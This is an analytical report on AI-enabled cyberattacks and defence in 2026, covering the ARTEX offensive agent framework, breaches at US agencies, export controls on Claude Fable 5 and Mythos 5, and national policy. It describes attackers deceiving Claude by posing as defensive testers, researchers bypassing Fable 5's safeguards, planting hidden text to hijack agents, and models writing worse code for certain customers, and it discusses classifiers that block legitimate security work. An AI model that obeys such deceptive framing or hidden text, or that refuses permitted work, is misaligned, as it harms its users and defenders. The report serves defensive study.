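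The lockout rule could not help against stolen credentials for an application that customers already trusted. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, describes such attacks as logging in rather than breaking in. Least privilege would have limited the damage, since a backup service rarely needs permission to create accounts or grant privileges.

Attackers who rarely succeed can still have many victims if they try enough targets. Suppose a skilled team attacks 50 targets in a week and gets into 10% of them, while agents attack 2,250 and get into 1%. The team has five victims and the agents have about 22. If every victim loses the same amount, the agents do more than four times as much damage.

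### Speed at the cost of stealth

Officials and security companies largely agree that these frameworks add speed and scale but no new methods. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA takes this view of ARTEX and four similar tools. Meyers likewise says that AI has produced no new classes of attack and that "we know how to defend against this stuff". The NCSC expresses the same view in the title of a November post that Chismon helped to write, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

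This is plausible because ARTEX relies on general-purpose models and on weaknesses that testers already know. That may change, because models from the same generation have found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and a framework that accepts any model could use that ability. The agencies describe what attackers were doing in autumn 2026, which may be less than the tools allow.

Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, quotes Joe Lin, whose company Twenty sells offensive cyber tools, as saying that attackers give up stealth and depth in return for speed. The FBI also describes a high volume of attempts that sets off alarms. Amazon executives are the main dissenters. According to the summary of DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, they say that attackers can blend in even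 when the tools leave recognisable traces. Both views could be right about different stages of an attack, since thousands of failed log-ons are easy to see but one successful sign-in by a trusted backup service looks normal.

A spy has more to lose from discovery than a criminal does, so spies who use a noisy tool like ARTEX probably do so before they have any access to lose. A failed attempt to enter a ministry does them little harm, especially if criminals use the same tool and the victim can't easily tell them apart. A group that gets in can switch to quieter methods. Storm-0940's efforts to secure lasting access after a fast entry fit that pattern. A spy who already had a hidden foothold in the same ministry would have good reason not to use ARTEX there.

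The noise helps defenders only if they can act on it in time. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes tools that breach corporate networks within hours and overwhelm defenders, which fits the shortage of incident responders that November. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. If an intruder needs three hours, an organisation that decides in one hour has a chance of stopping the attack, but one whose procedures allow 48 hours for a change will act too late, however good its detection is.

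That strengthens the case for automatic containment, though fixed rules can recognise patterns such as bursts of failed log-ons or accounts created within seconds of each other. Agents would help more in less obvious cases, such as deciding whether a backup service has a good reason to change a customer's administrator roles.

### The warnings of October to December

Microsoft extended its account in November with *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), which names six groups that have used the tool to speed up their existing methods. Microsoft uses the label "Typhoon" for Chinese state-backed groups (Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon), "Sleet" for North Korean ones (Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet), and "Storm" provisionally for groups it is still working to classify (Storm-0940 and Storm-3358).

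Salt Typhoon is the best known of the six. The US government blamed it for a long intrusion into American telecommunications networks that became public in 2024. The group could already break into networks without a free tool, so its use of ARTEX suggests that the tool saves even experienced attackers some work.

IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found another large campaign, in which a China-linked group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. They included foreign ministries on several continents, American semiconductor and defence organisations, and telecommunications companies, all typical targets for espionage. Attackers had also used ARTEX against banks in South Korea and Japan, where the data thefts caused national scandals.

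The FBI issued its first alert on 13 November. It warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. CISA issued its alert on 30 November, about the numerous incidents it had handled.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) widened the bureau's warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires the bureau to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable the tools are.

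Some of the warnings from these seven weeks overlap, so together they are weaker confirmation than they appear. The FBI's three-hour figure matches one Microsoft published three weeks earlier and may come from the same intrusions. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and CrowdStrike all sell protection against the attacks they describe. CISA's alert is stronger evidence because the agency sells nothing and had responded to the incidents itself.

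None of this shows how many such attacks there have been. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, notes that the FBI named no victims and didn't say how many incidents there were. It adds that Switzerland's cyber security centre had confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. Five attacks in one small country suggest a real but still limited problem there, though many victims probably can't tell whether an agent was involved. The summary also stresses that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, much as Anthropic described a year earlier.

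### The breaches at US agencies

The most serious claims concern three American government systems, and most of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times published the main accounts on 24 November and 4 December. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reprints the November account.

According to that story, intruders got into a system that the CIA and at least two other agencies use to analyse public material such as social media posts and commercial satellite images. The sources said the breach exposed some unclassified information but did not endanger classified material. Some of them believed the hackers had used ARTEX. Investigators did not know who was responsible, but two people said early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*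 (DiMolfetta, 2026) also relied on unnamed sources. One confirmed the breach, and another said the agencies had resolved it.

Ten days later, officials told the Times they were more confident that hackers linked to China had carried out the intrusion. Some officials and experts added that such hackers had probably also used ARTEX against the Department of Agriculture and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share. The table separates these claims from statements by named people or the agencies.

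| System | On the record | From unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy agencies' system for public material | The CIA declined to comment | Hackers got in, probably with ARTEX and probably linked to China; no classified data at risk | What they took |
| FBI crime database | President Trump and the director of national intelligence acknowledged an incident | Hackers linked to China probably used ARTEX | What they saw or changed |
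| Department of Agriculture | The department reported a security incident | Some internal applications went offline; hackers linked to China probably used ARTEX | Whether they took anything |

By the evening of 4 December, none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as disinformation meant to smear China. The Times said it was unclear how serious the breaches were, or whether they were more than opportunistic probing.

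CISA says only that it responded to incidents involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, and the FBI says only that attackers have used them against government and law enforcement since at least October. Neither has publicly linked the tools to any of the three systems in the table. Officials attribute a days-long outage at the National Security Agency and a nationwide grounding of aircraft, both in November, to technical problems, so not every recent government computer failure should be counted as part of the wave.

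The breach of the spy agencies' system could matter even though the information was unclassified. Commercial data can be revealing when someone combines several sets, and records of analysts' searches might show what interests them. But no one has publicly reported that the intruders obtained search records.

### From a public tool to a Chinese operator

In the November story, the use of ARTEX was one of the signs pointing to China, though a weak one. A Chinese engineer wrote the tool, but anyone could download it, and its interface works in English, Korean, Spanish and Japanese as well as Mandarin. Microsoft lists North Korean groups among the tool's users. ARTEX would also be a very convenient choice for an attacker who wanted investigators to blame China.

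The choice of AI model is weak evidence of an attacker's country. The FBI found that attackers most often connect ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper Flash family. But it says these models are popular because they have low costs, good performance and no visible safeguards, which would appeal to an attacker from any country.

As other groups adopt ARTEX, finding it in an intrusion becomes weaker evidence that a Chinese state-backed group was responsible. Suppose an investigator thinks, from the choice of target alone, that there is a 50% chance such a group broke into a system. If Chinese state-backed groups use ARTEX in 30% of their intrusions and the other plausible suspects use it in 10% of theirs, finding it raises the chance to 75%. If the other suspects use it in 20%, the chance rises only to 60%.

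Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told the Times that China's security services are often among the first to use a new tool. If so, the use of ARTEX would have been a better clue to their involvement in August than in November, by which time thousands of copies were in use.

A Chinese attacker is also not necessarily state-backed, so an investigator who was sure that the operator was in China would still need evidence of who gave the orders. Amazon found several groups with links to China using ARTEX for what looks like ordinary crime. One stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run the agents that searched for more keys. Another tried to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

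The attackers' own infrastructure and history provide better evidence. Microsoft tied the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 because network addresses that ConnectWise had published matched addresses from Microsoft's own investigations. The two sets of activity were only weeks apart, so the same group was probably behind both. The FBI warns that cloud addresses pass from one user to another, so an older match might mean nothing. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether the group works for the Chinese state.

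In an earlier case, in August 2026, the US Justice Department formally accused Chinese hackers of breaking into its own systems and those of NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. It said that a China-based company ran two platforms involved in the attacks, and that the company's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military (CNA, *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, 2026). Because the accusation identifies an operator and its customers, others can dispute or investigate it.

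Officials may have comparable evidence about the three newer breaches. They grew more confident between the two stories, and the security firm SpyCloud gave the Times research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. China is also a reasonable first suspect for an attack on American spy agencies. On the public evidence, Chinese involvement is likely, but the use of ARTEX adds little to that likelihood.

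### Tools built for defence, used in attacks

ARTEX is the clearest example so far of attackers using a tool that its maker offered to defenders. Much of the harm from these attacks would probably have happened without it, because the six groups Microsoft identified used it to speed up work they already did. They would probably have attacked many of the same ministries and suppliers, but fewer at once.

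The added harm may be greater among less skilled attackers, in which case headlines about spies may draw attention away from the larger part of the problem. Most of even Storm-0940's attempts failed, so Meyers overstates the change in saying that would-be hackers once had the intent but lacked the ability, and now need only the intent. But a criminal who could not previously have attacked a bank, and now succeeds once in a hundred attempts, does harm that ARTEX made possible.

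There is little public evidence of states attacking the agents defenders use. Accounts of the autumn wave describe weak passwords, unpatched servers and over-trusted applications. The closest cases are the Mastra attack and the Binance theft, both attributed to North Korean groups, and neither is known to have involved a SOC agent.

As with criminals, either states had easier ways in than attacking agents, or they attacked agents successfully and the victims didn't notice. If states had easier ways in, attacks on agents will become more common as organisations close them off. If victims are missing attacks, organisations should already be testing for them.

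Attackers' agents have weaknesses as well. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have found security flaws in ARTEX itself. Many users have also left its control panels open to the internet. An attacker's agent also has to read text that its target controls, so a defender could in principle plant text to mislead it. However, a failed agent does less harm to an attacker, who can start another, than to a hospital, which has patients to look after.

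### Would withholding ARTEX have helped?

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying that it was meant for authorised testing and denying responsibility for crimes that others committed with it. The withdrawal did not stop the tool from spreading. The FBI says that copies, modified versions and a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, remain in circulation. One count of internet data from June to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 (90%) of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and the news coverage probably attracted both honest and dishonest users.

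Never publishing ARTEX might have worked better, but attackers had alternatives. CISA also lists Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI, and PentAGI was public by April. States could also have built their own tools, as the group in Anthropic's report evidently did in 2025. Not having ARTEX would only have inconvenienced Salt Typhoon or Storm-0940.

The timing is the best argument on the other side. PentAGI was available for months without setting off a comparable wave. According to *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (Marchive, 2026), the wave appeared in Asia in September, within about two months of ARTEX's release. This suggests that ARTEX was easier to use or better. But cheap models were also improving quickly over the same months, and better models would have made every framework more dangerous. The dates alone can't show whether ARTEX or the improved models explain the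 wave.

Restricting the models would be another way to limit such tools, but the results so far are discouraging. In 2025, attackers deceived Claude by claiming they were running a defensive test. The FBI now says that DeepSeek's Flash models show no visible safeguards when a user describes the work as penetration testing. An honest tester and a criminal can type the same request, so there is little to distinguish them except their identity. Suppliers can verify their customers, but Amazon's investigation shows criminals using keys stolen from legitimate customers. Nobody can cut off an open-weight model that an attacker runs on their own computers.

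The 2025 case also shows that verification and monitoring can stop a campaign. Anthropic could see and stop this one because all of it ran through its model. An ARTEX user can switch to another model when one supplier blocks them, so no single company sees the whole operation. In this respect, free frameworks have strengthened attackers, even if the attackers use exactly the same techniques.

Withholding ARTEX would have kept it from defenders too. A small organisation that can't afford professional testers could use it to find its own vulnerabilities before an attacker did. How many did this is unknown, so it is hard to say whether publishing the tool did more harm than good. The developer could have offered it only to vetted testers at first, which would have kept part of the benefit, though one of them might have leaked it.

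Withholding ARTEX would probably have delayed attacks by some months, mainly those by less skilled criminals. That delay would have had some value, because ARTEX typically relies on known flaws that the victim has not patched. The median organisation takes more than a month to install a patch, so three extra months would have let many organisations fix those flaws. But the patches already existed, and organisations could have installed them whether or not anyone published ARTEX.

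## Dependence on a few model suppliers and on governments' permission

Withholding a dangerous tool from attackers usually means withholding it from defenders too, and this applies to AI models as much as to software like ARTEX. A defender who relies on someone else's model faces three dangers:

- Loss of service: the model stops working, or never becomes available.
- Foreign control: another country's government decides who may use the model.
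- Hidden tampering: the model keeps working, but someone has secretly made it behave badly in certain situations.

In June 2026, defenders lost access to two models, and allied countries found that the US government controlled their access. Chinese control over models that defenders use is so far only a fear, and the evidence on tampering comes from tests rather than attacks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

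On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

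On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to require a licence for both. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Anthropic needed the licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Lawfare calls the licence requirement the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

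Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, the withdrawal kept little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' arguments.

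Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to offer a competing model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reports that OpenAI agreed and that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after further government tests.

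| Users | Model | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Fable 5 | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July |
| Selected US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | About two weeks |
| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | Still waiting at the end of June |
| The public | GPT-5.6 | Launch delayed by about two weeks, to 9 July |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably agree to most requests.

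### What defenders lost

No one seems to have publicly measured how many break-ins or delayed repairs the June restrictions caused, in the United States or elsewhere. The best evidence is the opinion of security practitioners. In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (O'Connor, 2026), the threat researcher Thomas Roccia describes losing the models as frustrating, and 76 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. O'Connor and Roccia think the restrictions probably hurt defenders more than attackers, because sophisticated attackers had already built capable systems from other models and ignore export licensing.

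This argument is persuasive for states and experienced gangs but less so for novices. O'Connor and Roccia also argue that Mythos's main novelty is that it needs little engineering to do what skilled teams could already do. Attackers without engineering skill would gain most from that, so a restriction would also hold them back most.

The immediate harm to defenders was probably small. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short for many organisations to come to rely on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, which scored higher than Fable 5 at investigating logs in the tests by Kassianik, Nelson and Singer. In vulnerability research, people were already struggling to check and repair the flaws AI had found, so a few weeks without a better search tool would have delayed few repairs. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports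 that experts were telling defenders of industrial equipment that they did not need Mythos.

Losing a model after a year of daily use would be much worse, especially in a SOC. An agent as accurate as the one in *SIR-Bench* would dismiss about 3,260 of the 4,484 alerts an average team receives each day. If it stopped for 19 days and nothing replaced it, analysts would have about 62,000 extra alerts to read. O'Connor recommends that organisations keep an inventory of the models they use and have a substitute ready, as they would for any other critical system.

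Allies had less say than American customers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites a technology industry source who said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The worry is reasonable, even though the industry wants to sell abroad and would be expected to object. A European hospital that builds its defences around an American model could lose it through a decision by the US government, which European voters do not elect.

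### Special access for vetted defenders

Developers increasingly offer two versions of their most capable models, a public one with strict filters and a less restricted one for vetted customers. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as converging on this approach. Anthropic's two versions are Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), people approved for the highest level receive a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI first offered a limited preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

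Verifying a user's account can greatly reduce a model's refusals. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of attempts at hacking puzzles before the testers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's checks. Afterwards, it solved most of the puzzles.

The programmes work best for organisations with the staff to apply and the standing to be accepted. A large bank probably has both, but a town council or rural hospital may not know that it can apply. The June executive order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. A hospital given access to a model would still need someone to check its findings.

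When governments help choose partners, defenders can also be harmed by disputes that don't involve them. Chatham House notes that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, and that the two were still fighting over the label in court in July. There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the June withdrawal. But a company choosing a supplier now has to consider the supplier's relationship with the US government as well as the quality of its model.

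Developers can restrict access without a government order. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Defenders can still use existing models, but if vetted customers keep receiving new ones during the pause, the gap between them and everyone else will grow.

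### Filters that block security work

Anthropic uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to flag requests to Fable 5 that look dangerous. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, but also ambiguous ones, such as searching for software flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

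The June episode shows how this can hurt defenders. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do what Anthropic calls routine defensive work, which its first statement summarised as reading a body of code and fixing the flaws. Anthropic still trained the new filter to block that behaviour, and acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. O'Connor reports that Katie Moussouris, who read the research behind the government's decision, similarly sees finding, fixing and testing flaws as what defenders do every day.

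Anthropic has not said how often Fable 5 refuses legitimate security work. O'Connor and Roccia tested the model for weeks and found that it passed requests with almost any hint of cybersecurity to the less capable Opus 4.8, along with some questions unrelated to security. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Fable 5 refused every attack puzzle but did well at investigating logs, which suggests that the filters interfere much less with log investigation than with work on software flaws.

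Even a low error rate can be a nuisance for an agent, because an agent makes many requests per job. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of requests at random, an investigation that needed 40 requests would have a 55% chance of being interrupted at least once. Handing the blocked request to an older model is a sensible compromise because the work can continue, though the customer doesn't get the model it chose for that step.

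### Open-weight models and the Chinese supply

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers avoids most of these problems. Nobody else can switch the model off, and the organisation can remove filters that get in its way. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That was in September, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing, which helps attackers as much as defenders.

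The committees' Republican chairmen call American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk. They compare it to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

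Their main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, none of which is a security company. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. A SOC that built its triage around one model might face a similar delay.

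The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Airbnb and DoorDash have no contract with the developers and have paid them nothing, so the developers have no service to cut off. But a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because other companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into their own products.

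China's government could still restrict future versions. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing is apparently considering export limits that would cover open-weight models, and that Washington plans action against Chinese AI companies. A defender's existing copy would keep working, but it would become easier to mislead as attackers moved to better models. Open-weight models also did very badly against hidden instructions in the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, so using one makes a defender less dependent on a supplier but makes its agent easier to hijack.

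### Weaknesses that a buyer can't see

A model's developer could in principle train it to fail in particular circumstances, such as when it works for a certain country's government. Ordinary testing might miss this, because the model would work normally the rest of the time. Running the model on one's own servers would not remove the fault, because it would be in the model itself.

The most relevant evidence is a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which Arghire (2026) describes in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*. The model wrote less secure code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, and its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. If 19% is a relative increase, a model that normally produced 100 vulnerable programs would produce 119 for the contractor. The difference would matter to anyone using the model to write security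 patches.

The result doesn't prove that anyone sabotaged the model. A model can pick up associations with countries and customers from its training text without anyone intending it, and a saboteur would probably want a larger effect or one that was harder to detect. The extra flaws matter more to a defender than their cause. A buyer can test for this problem by giving a model the same task under different customers' names and comparing the results, but will find only the triggers they think to try.

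O'Connor raises a related danger that requires no tampering. Chinese models have restrictions on topics that are sensitive for the Chinese government, and an attacker could exploit these restrictions to make a malware-analysis system refuse to work. O'Connor gives no example of this happening.

### Keeping access while reducing dependence

RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the London defence think tank, argues that Britain should use the best foreign models while building alternatives. Tuncdogan thinks human experts can't replace these models, so refusing to use them would leave defenders below the new minimum standard. But relying on foreign models exposes Britain to changes in price, safety rules and export controls. The supplier would also see source code and system plans from defence and critical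 infrastructure, so its security would become a matter of national security.

Britain can't afford to build everything itself. Tuncdogan therefore proposes a British-controlled platform that chooses a model for each task according to how sensitive the task is. Routine work would go to the best commercial model, and classified work to an open-source or British one running locally. Organisations would run both kinds of model on some tasks and share the results with public bodies, which could then spend money where the local models fell furthest behind.

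The plan would give the most sensitive systems the weaker models, including ones that are easier to mislead with hidden text, a drawback Tuncdogan doesn't fully address. Using these models is acceptable for searching source code that attackers can't alter, but riskier for an agent that reads an intruder's log entries.

Switching between suppliers also protects a country only if the suppliers are unlikely to fail together. If each of two suppliers had an independent 5% chance of cutting off access in a given year, a customer would expect to lose both in the same year once every 400 years. If one government's decision could stop both, that might happen once every 20 years. In June 2026, the US government restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. A British platform that relied on those two companies would have had to switch to their older models,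 which stayed available, or to a model running in Britain.

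## What the evidence implies for national cyber defence policy

Besides choosing suppliers, governments have to decide how much work to give agents on their own networks, what to advise everyone else, and whether to spend money on finding flaws, fixing them or retiring the systems that contain them. In 2026 the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) jointly advised caution. Britain and the United States also announced plans much bolder than that advice.

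### The Five Eyes advice

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by ASD's ACSC and partner agencies, six in all from the five countries, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They advise giving an agent little access at first, widening it only when continuous evaluation supports this, and taking autonomy away after failures. An agent that is unsure should stop and ask a person. The agencies also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

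The evidence supports starting small, but limiting agents to "non-sensitive" tasks suits cyber defence badly because almost everything a security operations centre handles is sensitive, including staff emails and sign-in records. An organisation that followed this rule literally would have to give up using agents for alert triage, where trials have found the clearest gains.

Advice written for defenders is more permissive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), from the parent agency of ASD's ACSC, says a person should approve any action that has a high impact or changes a system's state. It allows AI to act alone if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It also says AI could carry out several response plans at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions.

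One of its examples is hard to reconcile with the joint guidance, which says never to grant agents broad access to sensitive data. In the example, a testing team gives a model "relatively broad permissions" and the organisation's system designs, identity records and known flaws, so that it can work out how an intruder might combine small weaknesses. This is a good use of AI, and it may well find routes that people would miss. But it leaves a system with wide access holding a list of the best ways into the organisation. A team could still get the benefit by running the analysis on a copy of the records, on an isolated machine, and deleting the copy afterwards.

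### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC helped write the cautious joint guidance, and is also developing the most ambitious public plan for defensive agents, Cyber Shield, which ministers first mentioned in April 2026. In May the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, described a blueprint that would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that it should be operational within five years.

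The design pairs "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend them. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists the six functions that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says it needs:

- agents reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to live systems
- a secure way for agents to cooperate, whether they work for the nation or for one organisation
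- automated discovery and mitigation of flaws
- sharing of what agents learn between organisations
- automated scanning of critical British networks
- rapid national measures, such as blocking malicious web domains.

According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC says some functions need significant research progress, and its plan to "test, iterate, scale" has no timetable. The NCSC intends to begin with government and critical sectors, and has invited AI laboratories, infrastructure operators and universities to help.

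Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly liked the government programme's ambition but doubted that it could be delivered. Michael Adjej of Illumio pointed to old infrastructure, slow patching and the cost of running AI on this scale in the public sector. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would fix the flaws that a national scanner found. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, finds that British organisations are often exposed through weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor authentication and bad configurations, which he thinks an AI agent might not flag. All three work for security companies that might sell to the programme, so they have no obvious reason to criticise it.

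Marriott's question is the most serious, because Project Glasswing has already found vulnerabilities faster than they were fixed. Jepson's point seems weaker as an objection to agents in general. Checking thousands of accounts for missing protections is repetitive and has a clear right answer, so it ought to suit agents, though someone still has to make reluctant staff use the protections.

Mistakes also do more harm at national scale. Suppose the shield's agents judge 100,000 unfamiliar web domains a day and wrongly block one in a thousand. They would cut the whole country off from 100 legitimate sites every day, whereas the same mistakes at a company would inconvenience only its own staff. Leaving the agents under the control of the organisations that own the systems, as the NCSC intends for critical infrastructure, limits this danger but gives up some of the speed that a national system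 is supposed to provide. It is sensible to build the scanning and sharing first. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes a similar NCSC plan, in which agents would identify weaknesses before progressing towards automated repair.

### American plans

The US national cyber strategy of March 2026 commits the government to using AI in cyber defence but gives little detail on how. It is much shorter than the 2018 and 2023 strategies, which ran to about 40 pages each (Defense One, 2026). It describes attackers disrupting healthcare, banking, food supply and water treatment (White House, 2026). The administration promises to adopt AI-powered tools to defend federal networks and to make it easier for agencies to buy them (Defense One, 2026). According to CPO Magazine, the strategy calls for rapid adoption of agentic AI in particular.

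The military's clearest public contribution to defensive agents is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, interviewed in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026), says the Pentagon has been pursuing AI adoption aggressively, but this adoption covers much more than cyber defence.

Civilian capacity is the obvious weak point. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* observed that the administration had offered no detailed plan for CISA to meet its responsibilities with limited resources. In October, while still recovering from major job cuts, CISA published a strategic plan promising closer partnerships and proactive defence (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). A week later, Geller reported that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI group (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).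 Experts warned that this could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators.

Buying agents quickly while cutting the staff who would supervise them is close to the opposite of the Five Eyes advice, which CISA co-wrote. Agents might make up for some of the lost labour in sorting alerts, but they can't replace an official whom a water company already trusts enough to call during an attack.

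### What the National Academies' experts propose

The National Academies say their consultation contains no formal recommendations, so its proposals are best read as priorities. The first is to raise the ordinary standard of security across society through better software, stronger practices, faster response and more sharing of threat information. The experts expect controls on models and hardware to delay the spread of AI capabilities at most. They also want long-term investment in continuous AI-driven defence, better ways to measure what AI can do, and incentives for security.

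Paul England, one of the authors, describes the central task as shortening the time between attackers' present advantage and a later advantage for defenders (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). The emphasis on incentives comes from experience with the early internet, when companies could easily demonstrate new features but not security, so they neglected security until large break-ins occurred. Reporting rules, professional standards and cyber insurance followed.

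The experts are keener on adoption than the Five Eyes agencies, and warn that critical infrastructure without AI-enabled defences would face autonomous attacks on a scale that people cannot handle. The two positions are compatible if governments adopt agents quickly for finding flaws and sorting alerts, and slowly for changing live systems. They still differ on how much harm waiting would do. A government that expects many fast attacks next year should accept more mistakes from its agents than one that expects a slow rise in attacks.

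### Agents that read before agents that act

It makes sense to begin with agents that only read, because this keeps most of the measured benefit and avoids most of the conceivable damage, which comes from agents acting. The main argument against this approach is that a read-only agent can't stop an intruder at night and can still dismiss a real attack.

The policy also needs a rule for when agents can move beyond read-only access. Without one, organisations will either keep agents read-only for ever or give them wider access because people have become used to them. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the Australian position that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature, but this does not specify how much assurance is enough.

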